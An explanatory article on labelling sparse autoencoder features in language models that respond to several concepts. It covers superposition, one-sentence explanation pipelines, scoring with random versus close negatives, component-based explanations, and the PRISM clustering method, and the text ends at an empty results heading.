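# Explaining sparse autoencoder features that respond to several concepts, and measuring how many they carry

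## Why one sentence often fails to explain a feature

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the next layer from them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers stand for and how the model uses them. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, much simpler network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope that each one stands for one concept, such as legal clauses or the colour blue.

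A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to read through, so a language model usually labels them. It takes passages on which a feature is active and writes one short explanation. This works well enough when the feature responds to a single thing. But many features respond to several unrelated things, and then one sentence either names only one of them or becomes so general that it also fits much text on which the feature is inactive. Some researchers have therefore replaced the single explanation with several components, each meant to name one concept. Others have tried to measure how many concepts a feature carries.

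### Why neurons respond to several things

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which is one number in a layer's list. Suppose a neuron has a high value on the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere, and that changing its value moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. We could then reasonably say that the neuron stands for blue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this as an example of an easily interpreted neuron. Such a neuron is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron has high values for two or more distinct concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Most neurons in current models seem to be polysemantic, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that both kinds can coexist in one layer, perhaps because the most important or frequent features get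 their own neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes $m$ features in only $d$ dimensions, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, so it cannot give every feature its own neuron. Suppose, in a toy case with two neurons and three concepts, that dogs activate only the first neuron, tax law only the second, and the colour blue both equally. The pair (1, 0) then means dogs, (0, 1) means tax law and (1, 1) means blue. Each neuron is polysemantic, since the first responds to dogs and blue and the second to tax law and blue. A passage about both dogs and tax law also gives (1, 1), so it cannot be distinguished from one about blue. Such collisions stay rare as long as each passage contains only a few of the concepts the model encodes. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the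 interference small.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes that result to sparse regularisation (a training penalty that keeps most activations at zero) and noise in the neurons. Having more features than neurons is therefore only one reason a unit might respond to several things.

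### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, one can try to recover the directions. Let $h$ be the vector of $d$ activations that a model produces for one token at one layer. The SAE first encodes it and then decodes the result:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

(Many implementations add a constant vector to $\hat{h}$.) The vector $z$ is the sparse code. It is several times longer than $h$, often four to eight times in the middle layers of a model, and has one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the feature's direction in the model's activation space. The output $\hat{h}$ is therefore a sum of directions, each weighted by its activation. Training adjusts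 the matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count gives the training procedure no gradient to follow. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate.

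The original SAE uses a sparsity penalty. Today it serves mainly as a baseline, because the penalty also makes the activations of clearly present features too small. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token, where $k$ is usually between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. The public SAE collections for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use JumpReLU, and the collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses top-k.

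None of these training objectives contains a term for interpretability. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes that SAEs that are optimal in sparsity and reconstruction are therefore routinely polysemantic, and that concepts that often occur together tend to end up in one feature. A small calculation with the loss above makes this plausible. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1 and appear together, so that $h = a + b$. Two separate features reconstruct $h$ perfectly with activations of 1 each, which add up to 2 in the penalty. A single merged feature along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The merged feature does worse when $a$ occurs alone, because its reconstruction then misses half of the squared length of $a$. Whether merging lowers the overall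 loss depends on how often the two concepts occur together.

Co-occurrence doesn't explain every such feature, since some combine things that rarely appear in the same passage. Another possible cause is a shortage of features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states that for each concept to have its own unit, there must be at least as many units as concepts. Nobody knows how many concepts a large model uses, so a dictionary of fixed size may be too small. A larger dictionary sometimes helps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature active on "bank" in both financial and geographical contexts splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a larger dictionary can also produce features that merely detect the token "bank" in any context.

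Absorption, which is closely related to splitting, also makes explanations inaccurate, but it is harder to notice. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of the first feature's direction. The explanation "words that start with S" then names the right concept but wrongly predicts that the feature will activate on "short".

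SAEs are still a clear improvement over neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) scored explanations for both. SAE features scored well above neurons, which scored only slightly above the features of randomly initialised SAEs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the methods that write such explanations, calls SAEs the default answer to polysemanticity, but not a complete one.

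### The one-sentence pipeline

The procedure for labelling features is older than their use in large models. It comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and kept, for each neuron, the 20 on which it was most active. They then gave GPT-4 these texts with the activation of every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A model that writes such explanations is called the explainer.

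To check the explanation, the team gave it to GPT-4 again, with different texts and without the true activations, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. In this report, the judge is the model that predicts activations from an explanation. This method, called simulation scoring, scores an explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Because a neuron is inactive on most text, the team also reported scores on a mix of strongly activating and randomly chosen passages.

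OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. It said short explanations were limited by polysemantic neurons and by neurons that might represent a single concept people have no word for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations in which OpenAI's method had the most confidence.

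Simulation is also expensive, since the judge has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper scores when they adapted the procedure to SAEs, and their version is a good guide to how a pipeline now runs:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and store the activations of every feature.
2. For each feature, select activating passages, cut them to 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which the feature is active, with the strength of each activation listed after the passage.
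3. Give the passages to the explainer and ask for a concise description of what they have in common.
4. Give the explanation to the judge with a mixture of activating and non-activating passages, without the marks, and ask which of them activate the feature.

The last step is detection scoring, in which the judge uses the explanation to classify passages as activating or not, five at a time. In the main experiments, each feature had 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. A companion score, fuzzing, marks the right tokens in some passages and the wrong ones in others, and the judge has to say which passages are marked correctly. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, reported in a July 2024 post that simulation cost about $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with $125 for detection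 or fuzzing. The cheaper scores are imperfect substitutes for simulation. Over some 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing and only 0.44 for detection.

The restriction to one explanation is partly a design choice. Paulo and colleagues instructed the explainer to write a short description and not to list possible explanations. An explainer that found three topics would have to drop two or describe what all three share. One explanation in their paper begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". That description fits a great deal of English text, but the explanation still reached a detection score of 0.68.

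Most methods for neurons still assign a single description to each, according to Feldhus and Kopf's review of late 2025, which describes simulation as the most widespread automatic test. On Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse features and their explanations, a typical entry is one phrase by GPT-4o mini, "terms related to various types of simulators and emulators". A newer type of explanation on the site gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. The extra context helps with some features, but the explainer still has to find something that the examples share. In one record, the explainer is given "itt", "of" and "Pak" from a personal name. It keeps looking for a "common thread" and ends up with the explanation that the unit picks out specific token sequences.

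### A feature with three topics

An invented example, the three-topic feature, lets us calculate what goes wrong. In a collection of 1,000,000 passages, it fires on 1,000, of which 600 are about units of time, 300 about encryption and 100 about weddings. These are the only passages in the collection about those topics.

The explanation depends on which passages the explainer receives. If passages about time produce the strongest activations, the 20 strongest may all be about time, and "units of time" is the natural explanation. A random draw of 20 activating passages would contain on average twelve about time, six about encryption and two about weddings, though about 12% of draws would contain none about weddings. The explainer then has to cover unrelated material in one sentence and may write something vague, such as "terms to do with planning and arrangements". Paulo and colleagues saw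 both tendencies in real features. Explanations from the strongest passages were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while sampling across the whole range gave better average scores but sometimes produced explanations too broad to mean much. One way to avoid this problem is to sort the passages into clusters before giving them to the explainer.

Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of activating passages that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered passages that activate the feature. "Units of time" covers 600 of the 1,000 activating passages and no others, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 100%. If the vague explanation covers all 1,000 activating passages and 200,000 others, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 1,000 out of 201,000, or about 0.5%.

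Suppose a judge who makes no mistakes applies both explanations to 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. With "units of time", the judge accepts 60 of the activating passages and rejects all the non-activating ones. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two success rates, is 80%. With the vague explanation, the judge accepts all 100 activating passages. That explanation also matches 200,000 of the 999,000 non-activating passages, or about a fifth, so the judge correctly rejects 80 of the 100 sampled. The balanced accuracy is 90%, so the worse explanation scores higher. It would continue to score higher until it matched almost 400,000 non-activating passages.

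| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1, all passages | F1, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Units of time" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vague explanation | 100% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| "Units of time, encryption or weddings" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, a standard way to combine them, and it is low if either is low. Over the whole collection, it ranks the explanations sensibly. On the sample with equal numbers, it fails in the same way as balanced accuracy, because the ratio of activating passages to others is 500 times what it would be if two in every thousand passages were activating, and a thousand times what it is in the whole collection.

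 In the collection they are one passage in a thousand, and in the sample one in two.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same weakness in a systematic comparison of 18 scores. One of their checks takes a correct explanation and adds random inputs to the set it covers until that set is twice the correct size. A sound score should fall by at least 0.001 for nearly every unit. F1 fell by that much for 99.8% of the units, but balanced accuracy did for only 53.7%. Correlation passed on uniformly drawn inputs (99.9%) but failed on the mixture of strongest and random inputs that is common in simulation scoring (60.3%). The units were neurons and linear probes, not SAE features, but the team traced the failures to units that activate on few inputs, and SAE features are designed to activate rarely. For the three-topic feature, doubling the coverage of a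 perfect explanation cuts precision to 50% but lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, which is less than the 0.001 needed to pass.

EleutherAI itself warned that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and that the problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific. A harder test would use close negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

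### Unions, compositions and broad concepts

The last row of the table suggests an easy cure, which is to let the explanation be a list. A list is the right form only for some features, however. The three-topic feature is a union: it fires on A or on B, and a passage about encryption activates it without any help from time or weddings. A composed feature fires on one concept that has parts A and B, and needs both. "Flying bird" is an example from Oikarinen and colleagues. A bird on a branch does not activate such a feature, and neither does an aeroplane. (They use the word "composition" more loosely, for "water OR river" as well.)

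An explanation that names only one part of a union, such as "units of time", is too narrow and lowers recall. For a composition, naming only one part makes the explanation too broad and lowers precision, since "bird" also covers the many birds that aren't flying. Testing passages that contain only one of the parts distinguishes the two cases, because these passages activate a union feature but not a composed one.

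A broad concept with many instances can look like a union of several concepts in a list of activating passages. A feature that fires on "seconds", "fortnight" and "decade" may respond to a single concept, units of time. This can be tested on instances the explainer has not seen. If the concept is right, "century" should also activate the feature, whereas an explanation that lists only the three observed words would wrongly predict that it does not. No familiar concept fits the three-topic feature in this way, because any concept general enough to include both encryption and weddings also includes thousands of subjects on which the feature does not fire.

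Real features do not always fit into one of these classes. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". It is a composition, because "stop" alone does not make it fire. Its other part could be a union of the two words or the single broader concept of negative contractions. Deciding between these would require passages with "can't stop" or "didn't stop".

Even if we knew exactly when a feature fires, we could not determine from that alone how many concepts it carries. For example, the 600 passages about time could be divided into 350 about clock time and 250 about the calendar. The explanation would then have four components instead of three, and its recall and precision would still be 100%. One could continue dividing until every passage had its own component. Recall and precision measure only what the components cover together, so they give no reason to stop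 at three.

Definitions of a concept also do not settle the level at which to count. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and units of time, the calendar and months all fit that definition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats such hierarchies as nested sets, with the narrower concept inside the broader one, which makes the relation precise but does not single out a level. SAEs do not provide one either, since a larger dictionary often splits a feature that a smaller one leaves whole. A count of concepts therefore means little unless one also knows how finely the method divides them, and two methods can give different counts for the same feature without either being wrong.

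## Explanations made of components, tested on close negatives

Letting an explanation list several concepts helps only if the test scores such lists above vague explanations, and with random negatives the vague explanation of the three-topic feature still scored 90%. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a NeurIPS paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), changes both the explanation and the test. It argues that automatic explanations are too broad and ignore polysemanticity, and proposes a structured format made of components, an explainer that revises its explanations in a tree, and a similarity-based search for close negatives. It reports that the format and the tree both improve explanations, though the abstract gives no figures for either.

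### How a judge combines components

The natural rule for a union feature is that a passage should activate it if it matches at least one component. The explanation of the three-topic feature then lists "units of time", "encryption" and "weddings", and the judge checks a passage against each. If the judge predicts activation strength instead of yes or no, it can take the highest of its three predictions. Adding them up would assume that a passage on two of the topics activates the feature more strongly than a passage on one, which needs a separate test.

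When a feature fires only on a combination of conditions, the whole combination belongs in one component. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a suitable component is "the word 'stop' directly after a negative contraction". An explainer that listed "stop" and "negative contractions" as separate components would predict activation on every "stop" and every "don't", which would keep recall at 100% but sharply reduce precision. The format therefore needs "or" between components and "and" between the conditions within a component.

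A single sentence could hold the same content, but separate components let the judge report which one matched, so the explainer can tell where a mistake came from. If the explainer had written "units of measurement" instead of "units of time", for example, passages about kilometres and kilograms would cause false positives, all under that first component. The explainer could then rewrite that component and leave the others alone. If an activating passage matches no component, the explainer needs to add one or widen an existing one.

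When a one-sentence explanation fails a test, the result doesn't show which part is wrong, and the easiest repair is to make the sentence vaguer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) says that explanations based on activating text are often broad summaries of material that occurs together, and cites evidence that more context can make explanations vaguer. A component format at least lets the explainer list the extra material separately.

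### Finding passages that almost activate the feature

Similarity searches often compare passages using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that passages with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. For each activating passage, the search ranks the rest of the collection by the angle between the vectors and keeps the nearest passages that don't activate the feature. For the three-topic feature, these might concern meeting agendas, sharing passwords with colleagues, or funerals.

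Suppose the vague explanation, "terms to do with planning and arrangements", matches 90% of these close negatives, compared with about 20% of random ones. A perfect judge still accepts all 100 activating passages but now rejects only 10 of the 100 negatives, so balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 55%. The correct three-component explanation still scores 100%, and "units of time" still scores 80%, which is now higher than the vague explanation's score.

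| Explanation | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Units of time" | 80% | 80% |
| Vague explanation | 90% | 55% |
| "Units of measurement, encryption or weddings" | 99.5% | 85% |
| "Units of time, encryption or weddings" | 100% | 100% |

The third row assumes that measurements other than time appear in 1% of the random negatives and 30% of the close ones. Testing on 100 random negatives would reveal one mistake on average, too few to tell this explanation from the correct one. Only some of the negatives need to be close. In this example, "units of time" scores higher than the vague explanation once slightly under 30% of the negatives are close.

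Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that their similarity-based evaluation exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. Such a test should reveal a bias toward broad explanations.

Other tests still use the easiest possible negatives. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model to read an explanation and write five sentences that should activate the feature strongly and five that should not, which must be "completely unrelated" to the explanation. These negatives cannot reveal when an explanation is too broad, because the explanation covers none of them. The positive sentences are more useful, since most sentences about planning in general would not activate the three-topic feature. But the explanation "units of time" would get full marks, because five sentences about time would activate the feature, five unrelated ones almost certainly wouldn't, and none would test encryption. The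 prompt also lets the model leave out some of the groups an explanation mentions, so a wrong component could go untested.

Close negatives can also be chosen by the similarity between features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones. It also includes up to 50 harder negatives, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These are harder because features with similar directions often have explanations that are hard to tell apart.

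McCann (2026) studied a public set of 722 human-annotated features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. An annotation applied to 3.07 features on average, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with another, which McCann calls descriptive collision. Some of these features may fire on nearly the same text, in which case sharing a label does little harm. But if three features with one label fire on separate sets of passages of equal size, the label's precision is at most a third for each. If the negatives for one feature came from the other two features' passages, the label would score 50%, no better than guessing. Random negatives would seldom include those passages.

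The kind of similarity used to choose close negatives should suit the feature. A search by subject alone gives a weak test for features tied to particular words or grammar. For "Don't stop the car here", it may return a passage about parking, which the judge rejects easily. "Stop the car here" is a much better test because it removes only the contraction and keeps the other words.

Close negatives can also make a good explanation look bad. If absorption has left a feature inactive on "short", a search for similar words could return "short" many times, and the explanation "words that start with S" would score lower. The explainer should add "short" as an exception, because discarding the concept would make the explanation worse.

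A good score on close negatives does not measure an explanation's precision over ordinary text. An explanation that wrongly accepts just 1% of the inactive passages in the invented collection produces 9,990 false positives alongside 1,000 true positives. These false positives matter when predicted activations are used in the model itself. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes an especially demanding test that replaces the real activations with predicted ones while the model runs and checks whether its performance suffers. Paulo and Belrose tried this in 2025, with mostly negative results.

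### Writing counterexamples instead of searching for them

If a collection contains no passage that separates two possible explanations, a language model can write one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used this approach on features that seem to respond to reasoning. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference in activation between worked-out reasoning and other text. Selecting features this way is common, but the two kinds of text also differ in style, so a feature with a large difference may respond only to words such as "wait" or "therefore".

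The first test inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active. The team calls a feature token-driven if its average activation rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations. The team then tested the features that the tokens did not explain. A language model proposed what each one detects and wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the conversational style of a reasoning trace. The model also paraphrased strongly activating reasoning so that the activation dropped but the meaning stayed the same.

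No feature met the full definition of a reasoning feature, which requires activating on reasoning, staying inactive on other text with the same phrases, and staying active when the wording changes. The team calls this definition intentionally strict. A feature that fails it could still carry some information about reasoning, but "reasoning" alone would predict its activations badly.

The paraphrases can show that the feature responds to less than the explainer thought, whereas close negatives can only show that an explanation covers too much. For example, a paraphrase for the "weddings" component might describe two people exchanging rings in front of their families without using a word like "bride" or "wedding". If the three-topic feature stays inactive on that passage, the component should name the words instead of the topic.

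The same paper offers a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour the words. Suppose the activations on reasoning text are

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spread evenly over $k-1$ other perpendicular directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, and the code minimises the original SAE's loss, with penalty constant $\lambda$. The expected squared length that the code retains from the second part is then at most

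$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.9. The code retains at most 48% of the varied part's squared length if that part spreads over 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if it spreads over 900. This is because the penalty reduces the size of every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets entries smaller than that to zero. The cue loses little because it has one large entry, while the varied part's many small entries mostly disappear.

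This case is idealised, since it assumes a perfect dictionary and ignores how training would produce one. Ma, Liang and colleagues use it to motivate the experiments. It still explains how the mistaken label could arise. Every activating passage contains reasoning, so "reasoning" is a sensible guess until someone separates the cue from the content.

### Revising explanations in a tree

A tree search treats each explanation as a node and its revisions as branches. The explainer writes several revisions of an explanation, the judge scores them, and the search continues from the best. The search can keep more than one candidate at a time, unlike repeated editing of a single draft.

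The three-topic feature shows why that can matter. Suppose the first two drafts are "units of time" and the vague explanation. With random negatives they score 80% and 90%, so a search that keeps only the better one drops "units of time" and continues revising the vague explanation. A search that keeps both can extend "units of time" to "units of time or encryption" at the next step. This covers 90% of the activating passages and no others, so its balanced accuracy is 95%, above the vague explanation's 90%. Adding weddings raises it to 100%.

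With close negatives, "units of time" leads from the start, 80% to 55%, and even the simpler search finds the right path. A better test makes the tree less necessary in this example. Measuring how much each contributes on real features would require running the same explainer with and without the tree, with both kinds of negatives, and with both formats.

The search is expensive because each node requires another round of writing and scoring. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its standard pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per explanation, a tree search with twelve explanations per feature would cost about $15,600 with Llama or $102,000 with Claude.

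It isn't clear that repeated revision is worth the effort. For the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a team checked by hand the explanations that Delphi, EleutherAI's software, gave for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE, and judged that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and others described the input when the feature was about the model's next output. The team then built an agent, a language model with tools, that could test and refine its own hypotheses, but it only matched Delphi's scores. *SAGE* (2025) also uses an agent, which tests and refines several hypotheses in rounds.

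Human experts with the full set of tools on Neuronpedia scored lower than both Delphi and the agent, which raises some doubt about the score. If the score hardly penalises broad explanations, an agent can fix many of them without raising the score, and the equal result would be weak evidence about the quality of the revisions. The result is still a reason not to assume that more rounds produce better explanations.

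Luck also inflates the score of the best explanation in a tree. Suppose the judge tests twelve equally good explanations on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, and each has a true balanced accuracy of 80%. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twelve would score about 86.5% on average. In practice, the judge tests all twelve on the same passages, so the inflation is smaller, but the winner's reported score should still come from passages that weren't used to choose it.

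### When another component stops helping

The main objection to components is that they make it too easy to raise the score. Adding one never lowers recall, since every passage that matched the explanation before still matches it. With enough components, an explainer can perfectly fit the passages it has seen by describing each one. The explanation can't be checked against a ground truth either because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, SAE features don't have one.

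The danger is greatest for what *DECODE* calls noisy activation, where a feature fires on varied examples without a coherent pattern. Suppose an explainer receives 20 such passages and writes 20 components, each narrow enough to fit only its own passage. Recall is then 100% on those 20 passages and close to zero on new ones. Components broad enough to match new activating passages would also match many passages on which the feature is inactive. A test therefore needs new activating passages to detect memorised components, and close negatives to detect overly broad ones.

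*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a separation, although each of its explanations is a single sentence. The passages for writing explanations and those for testing them come from different articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. If both sets included passages from the same article, they could share names and phrases, and a component that only memorised these could pass the test. Two language models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, test each other's explanations rather than their own.

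The test set has to be large enough to include the rarer topics. A sample of 50 activating passages for the three-topic feature would contain about five on weddings, with only a 0.5% chance of containing none. But a topic that made up 1% of the activating passages would be missing from 60% of such samples, so a component for it could be correct and still add nothing to the score.

Testing explanations on new passages does not prevent one concept from being needlessly split into several components, because "clock time" and "the calendar" together fit new text as well as "units of time" does. One remedy is a fixed penalty for each component. The table shows scores for the three-topic feature under two penalties. The scores are the same with random and close negatives because none of these explanations covers an inactive passage.

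| Components | Balanced accuracy | After 2 points per component | After 6 points per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Time, encryption | 95 | 91 | 83 |
| Time, encryption, weddings | 100 | 94 | 82 |
| Clock time, calendar, encryption, weddings | 100 | 92 | 76 |

With a penalty of 2 points, the explanation has the intended three components, but with a penalty of 6 it loses weddings. A component that covers a new share $s$ of the activating passages, and no inactive ones, raises balanced accuracy by $s/2$, so it is kept under a penalty $c$ only if $s > 2c$. The penalty therefore determines how rare a concept can be before the explanation omits it, and anyone who counts components should state the penalty they used.

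Another remedy is to have the explainer try merging two components into one broader description, which the judge scores on new activating passages and close negatives. "Clock time" and "the calendar" can merge into "units of time" without lowering the score. Encryption and weddings can't merge, because a description broad enough for both would match many close negatives. This rule doesn't penalise rare concepts, but it favours the broadest description that passes, so the result depends on how close the negatives are. With only random negatives, "units of measurement" might also pass.

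### Comparing layers

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also analysed how the complexity and polysemanticity of features change across a model's layers, but the abstract does not give the direction. With a component format, polysemanticity can be measured as the number of components, and complexity as how much each component has to specify. "Weddings, encryption or units of time" is polysemantic but simple, whereas "the word 'stop' directly after a negative contraction" is more complex but has only one component. The formal language in *Semantic Regexes* (2026) also lets users measure the complexity of features across layers.

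Comparing the number of components across layers can mislead when the components describe only the input. For example, a late-layer feature that makes the model more likely to write "trust" next might fire in passages about banking, marriage and medicine. An explainer given only those passages could list three topics, although the feature has one effect on the output. If such features are more common in late layers, the average number of components would be higher there even if the features did not combine more concepts.

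Liu and Deng show that this balance changes with depth, and differently in different models. They used the model's own weights to find the output tokens that each feature promotes, and counted the features whose tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of these features rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Features tied to recognisable input tokens were common in the early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, the share of features with coherent output tokens was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, averaging about 25%.

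These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but an intervention supports what the measure indicates about output. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off features with coherent output tokens and compared each with a similar-sized feature that lacked them. Across the 16 sets of comparisons, the feature with coherent output tokens had the larger effect on the expected token in 88% to 100% of pairs. For features like these, researchers need to check a list of input topics against the output before counting its entries as separate concepts.

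## PRISM: one explanation for each cluster of passages

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues group the passages that activate a feature most strongly by similarity, then generate a separate explanation for each group. This way, the explainer doesn't have to detect several topics in a mixed set of passages. They apply the method to neurons as well as SAE features. In the slides for a talk about PRISM, Kopf and colleagues argue that standard pipelines create an "illusion of monosemanticity" because they assume one concept per feature from the start.

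### From passages to clusters

PRISM produces its explanations in four steps:

1. Run excerpts of web text, each cut or padded to 512 tokens, through the model and record the feature's average activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced levels between the 99th and the 100th percentile of those averages.
3. Turn each excerpt into a vector with an embedding model and sort the vectors into five clusters.
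4. For each cluster, give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, with brackets around the most active tokens, and ask for a short description of what they share.

The sorting uses k-means, a standard algorithm in which k is the number of clusters. It starts with k points as centres and assigns each excerpt to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means doesn't need a list of topics in advance, but it does need a value for k, which PRISM sets to five for every feature.

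Spacing the excerpts across the top 1% of activations gives more variety than taking only the strongest. The range could probably be wider still, because explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored about the same when the excerpts came from the top 25% instead.

The percentile rule suits neurons better than SAE features. A neuron has some value on every excerpt, so the top percentile contains the excerpts that activate it most, but an SAE feature is exactly zero on most text. If a feature is active on one excerpt in a thousand, as the three-topic feature is, then only 100 of the 1,000 sampled excerpts activate it. The other 900 still affect the cluster centres. Computing the percentiles over activating excerpts alone would avoid this.

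The clusters also depend on the subject of the whole excerpt, because the embedding model receives all 512 tokens without any indication of which ones activated the feature. A cluster can therefore combine unrelated topics. For one Gemma feature, PRISM explained a single cluster as "Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes, and savings accounts" and counted these four topics as one component.

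The procedure takes about nine minutes per feature on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need about 100 days for an SAE with 16,000 features, so PRISM is more practical for examining selected features than for labelling every feature in an SAE.

### Testing an explanation with generated passages

To score an explanation, Gemini writes ten passages that include the concept it describes. The team runs these through the model, together with 1,000 control passages drawn at random from Cosmopedia, a large collection of synthetic text. Each passage gets one number, the feature's average activation over its tokens. Let $A_1$ be the $m = 10$ numbers for the concept and $A_0$ the $n = 1{,}000$ numbers for the controls. The AUC is

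$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the concept passage has the higher activation and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen passage about the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control passage. A perfect explanation scores 1 and an irrelevant one should score about 0.5.

Read literally, the formula gives no credit for ties, so an SAE feature that is zero on all 1,010 passages would score 0, as if its explanation were the opposite of the truth. Standard software counts a tie as half a win, which gives this feature 0.5. The published scores for SAE features only make sense if ties were counted this way, because features that are zero on most of the test passages would otherwise pull the averages far below 0.5.

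The mean activation difference (MAD) compares the two averages instead of the ranks:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_0}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the average activations on the concept and control passages, and $s_0$ is the standard deviation over the controls. If a feature is almost always inactive on the controls, $s_0$ is tiny, so one activating passage can produce a very large MAD. The published benchmark therefore gives only the share of cases in which the MAD is positive.

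As in *SAEExplainer*, passages generated from the explanation show when it is vague but not when it omits a topic. For the three-topic feature, the vague explanation would score close to 0.5 even against random controls, and "units of time" would score almost 1.

### Results for neurons and SAE features

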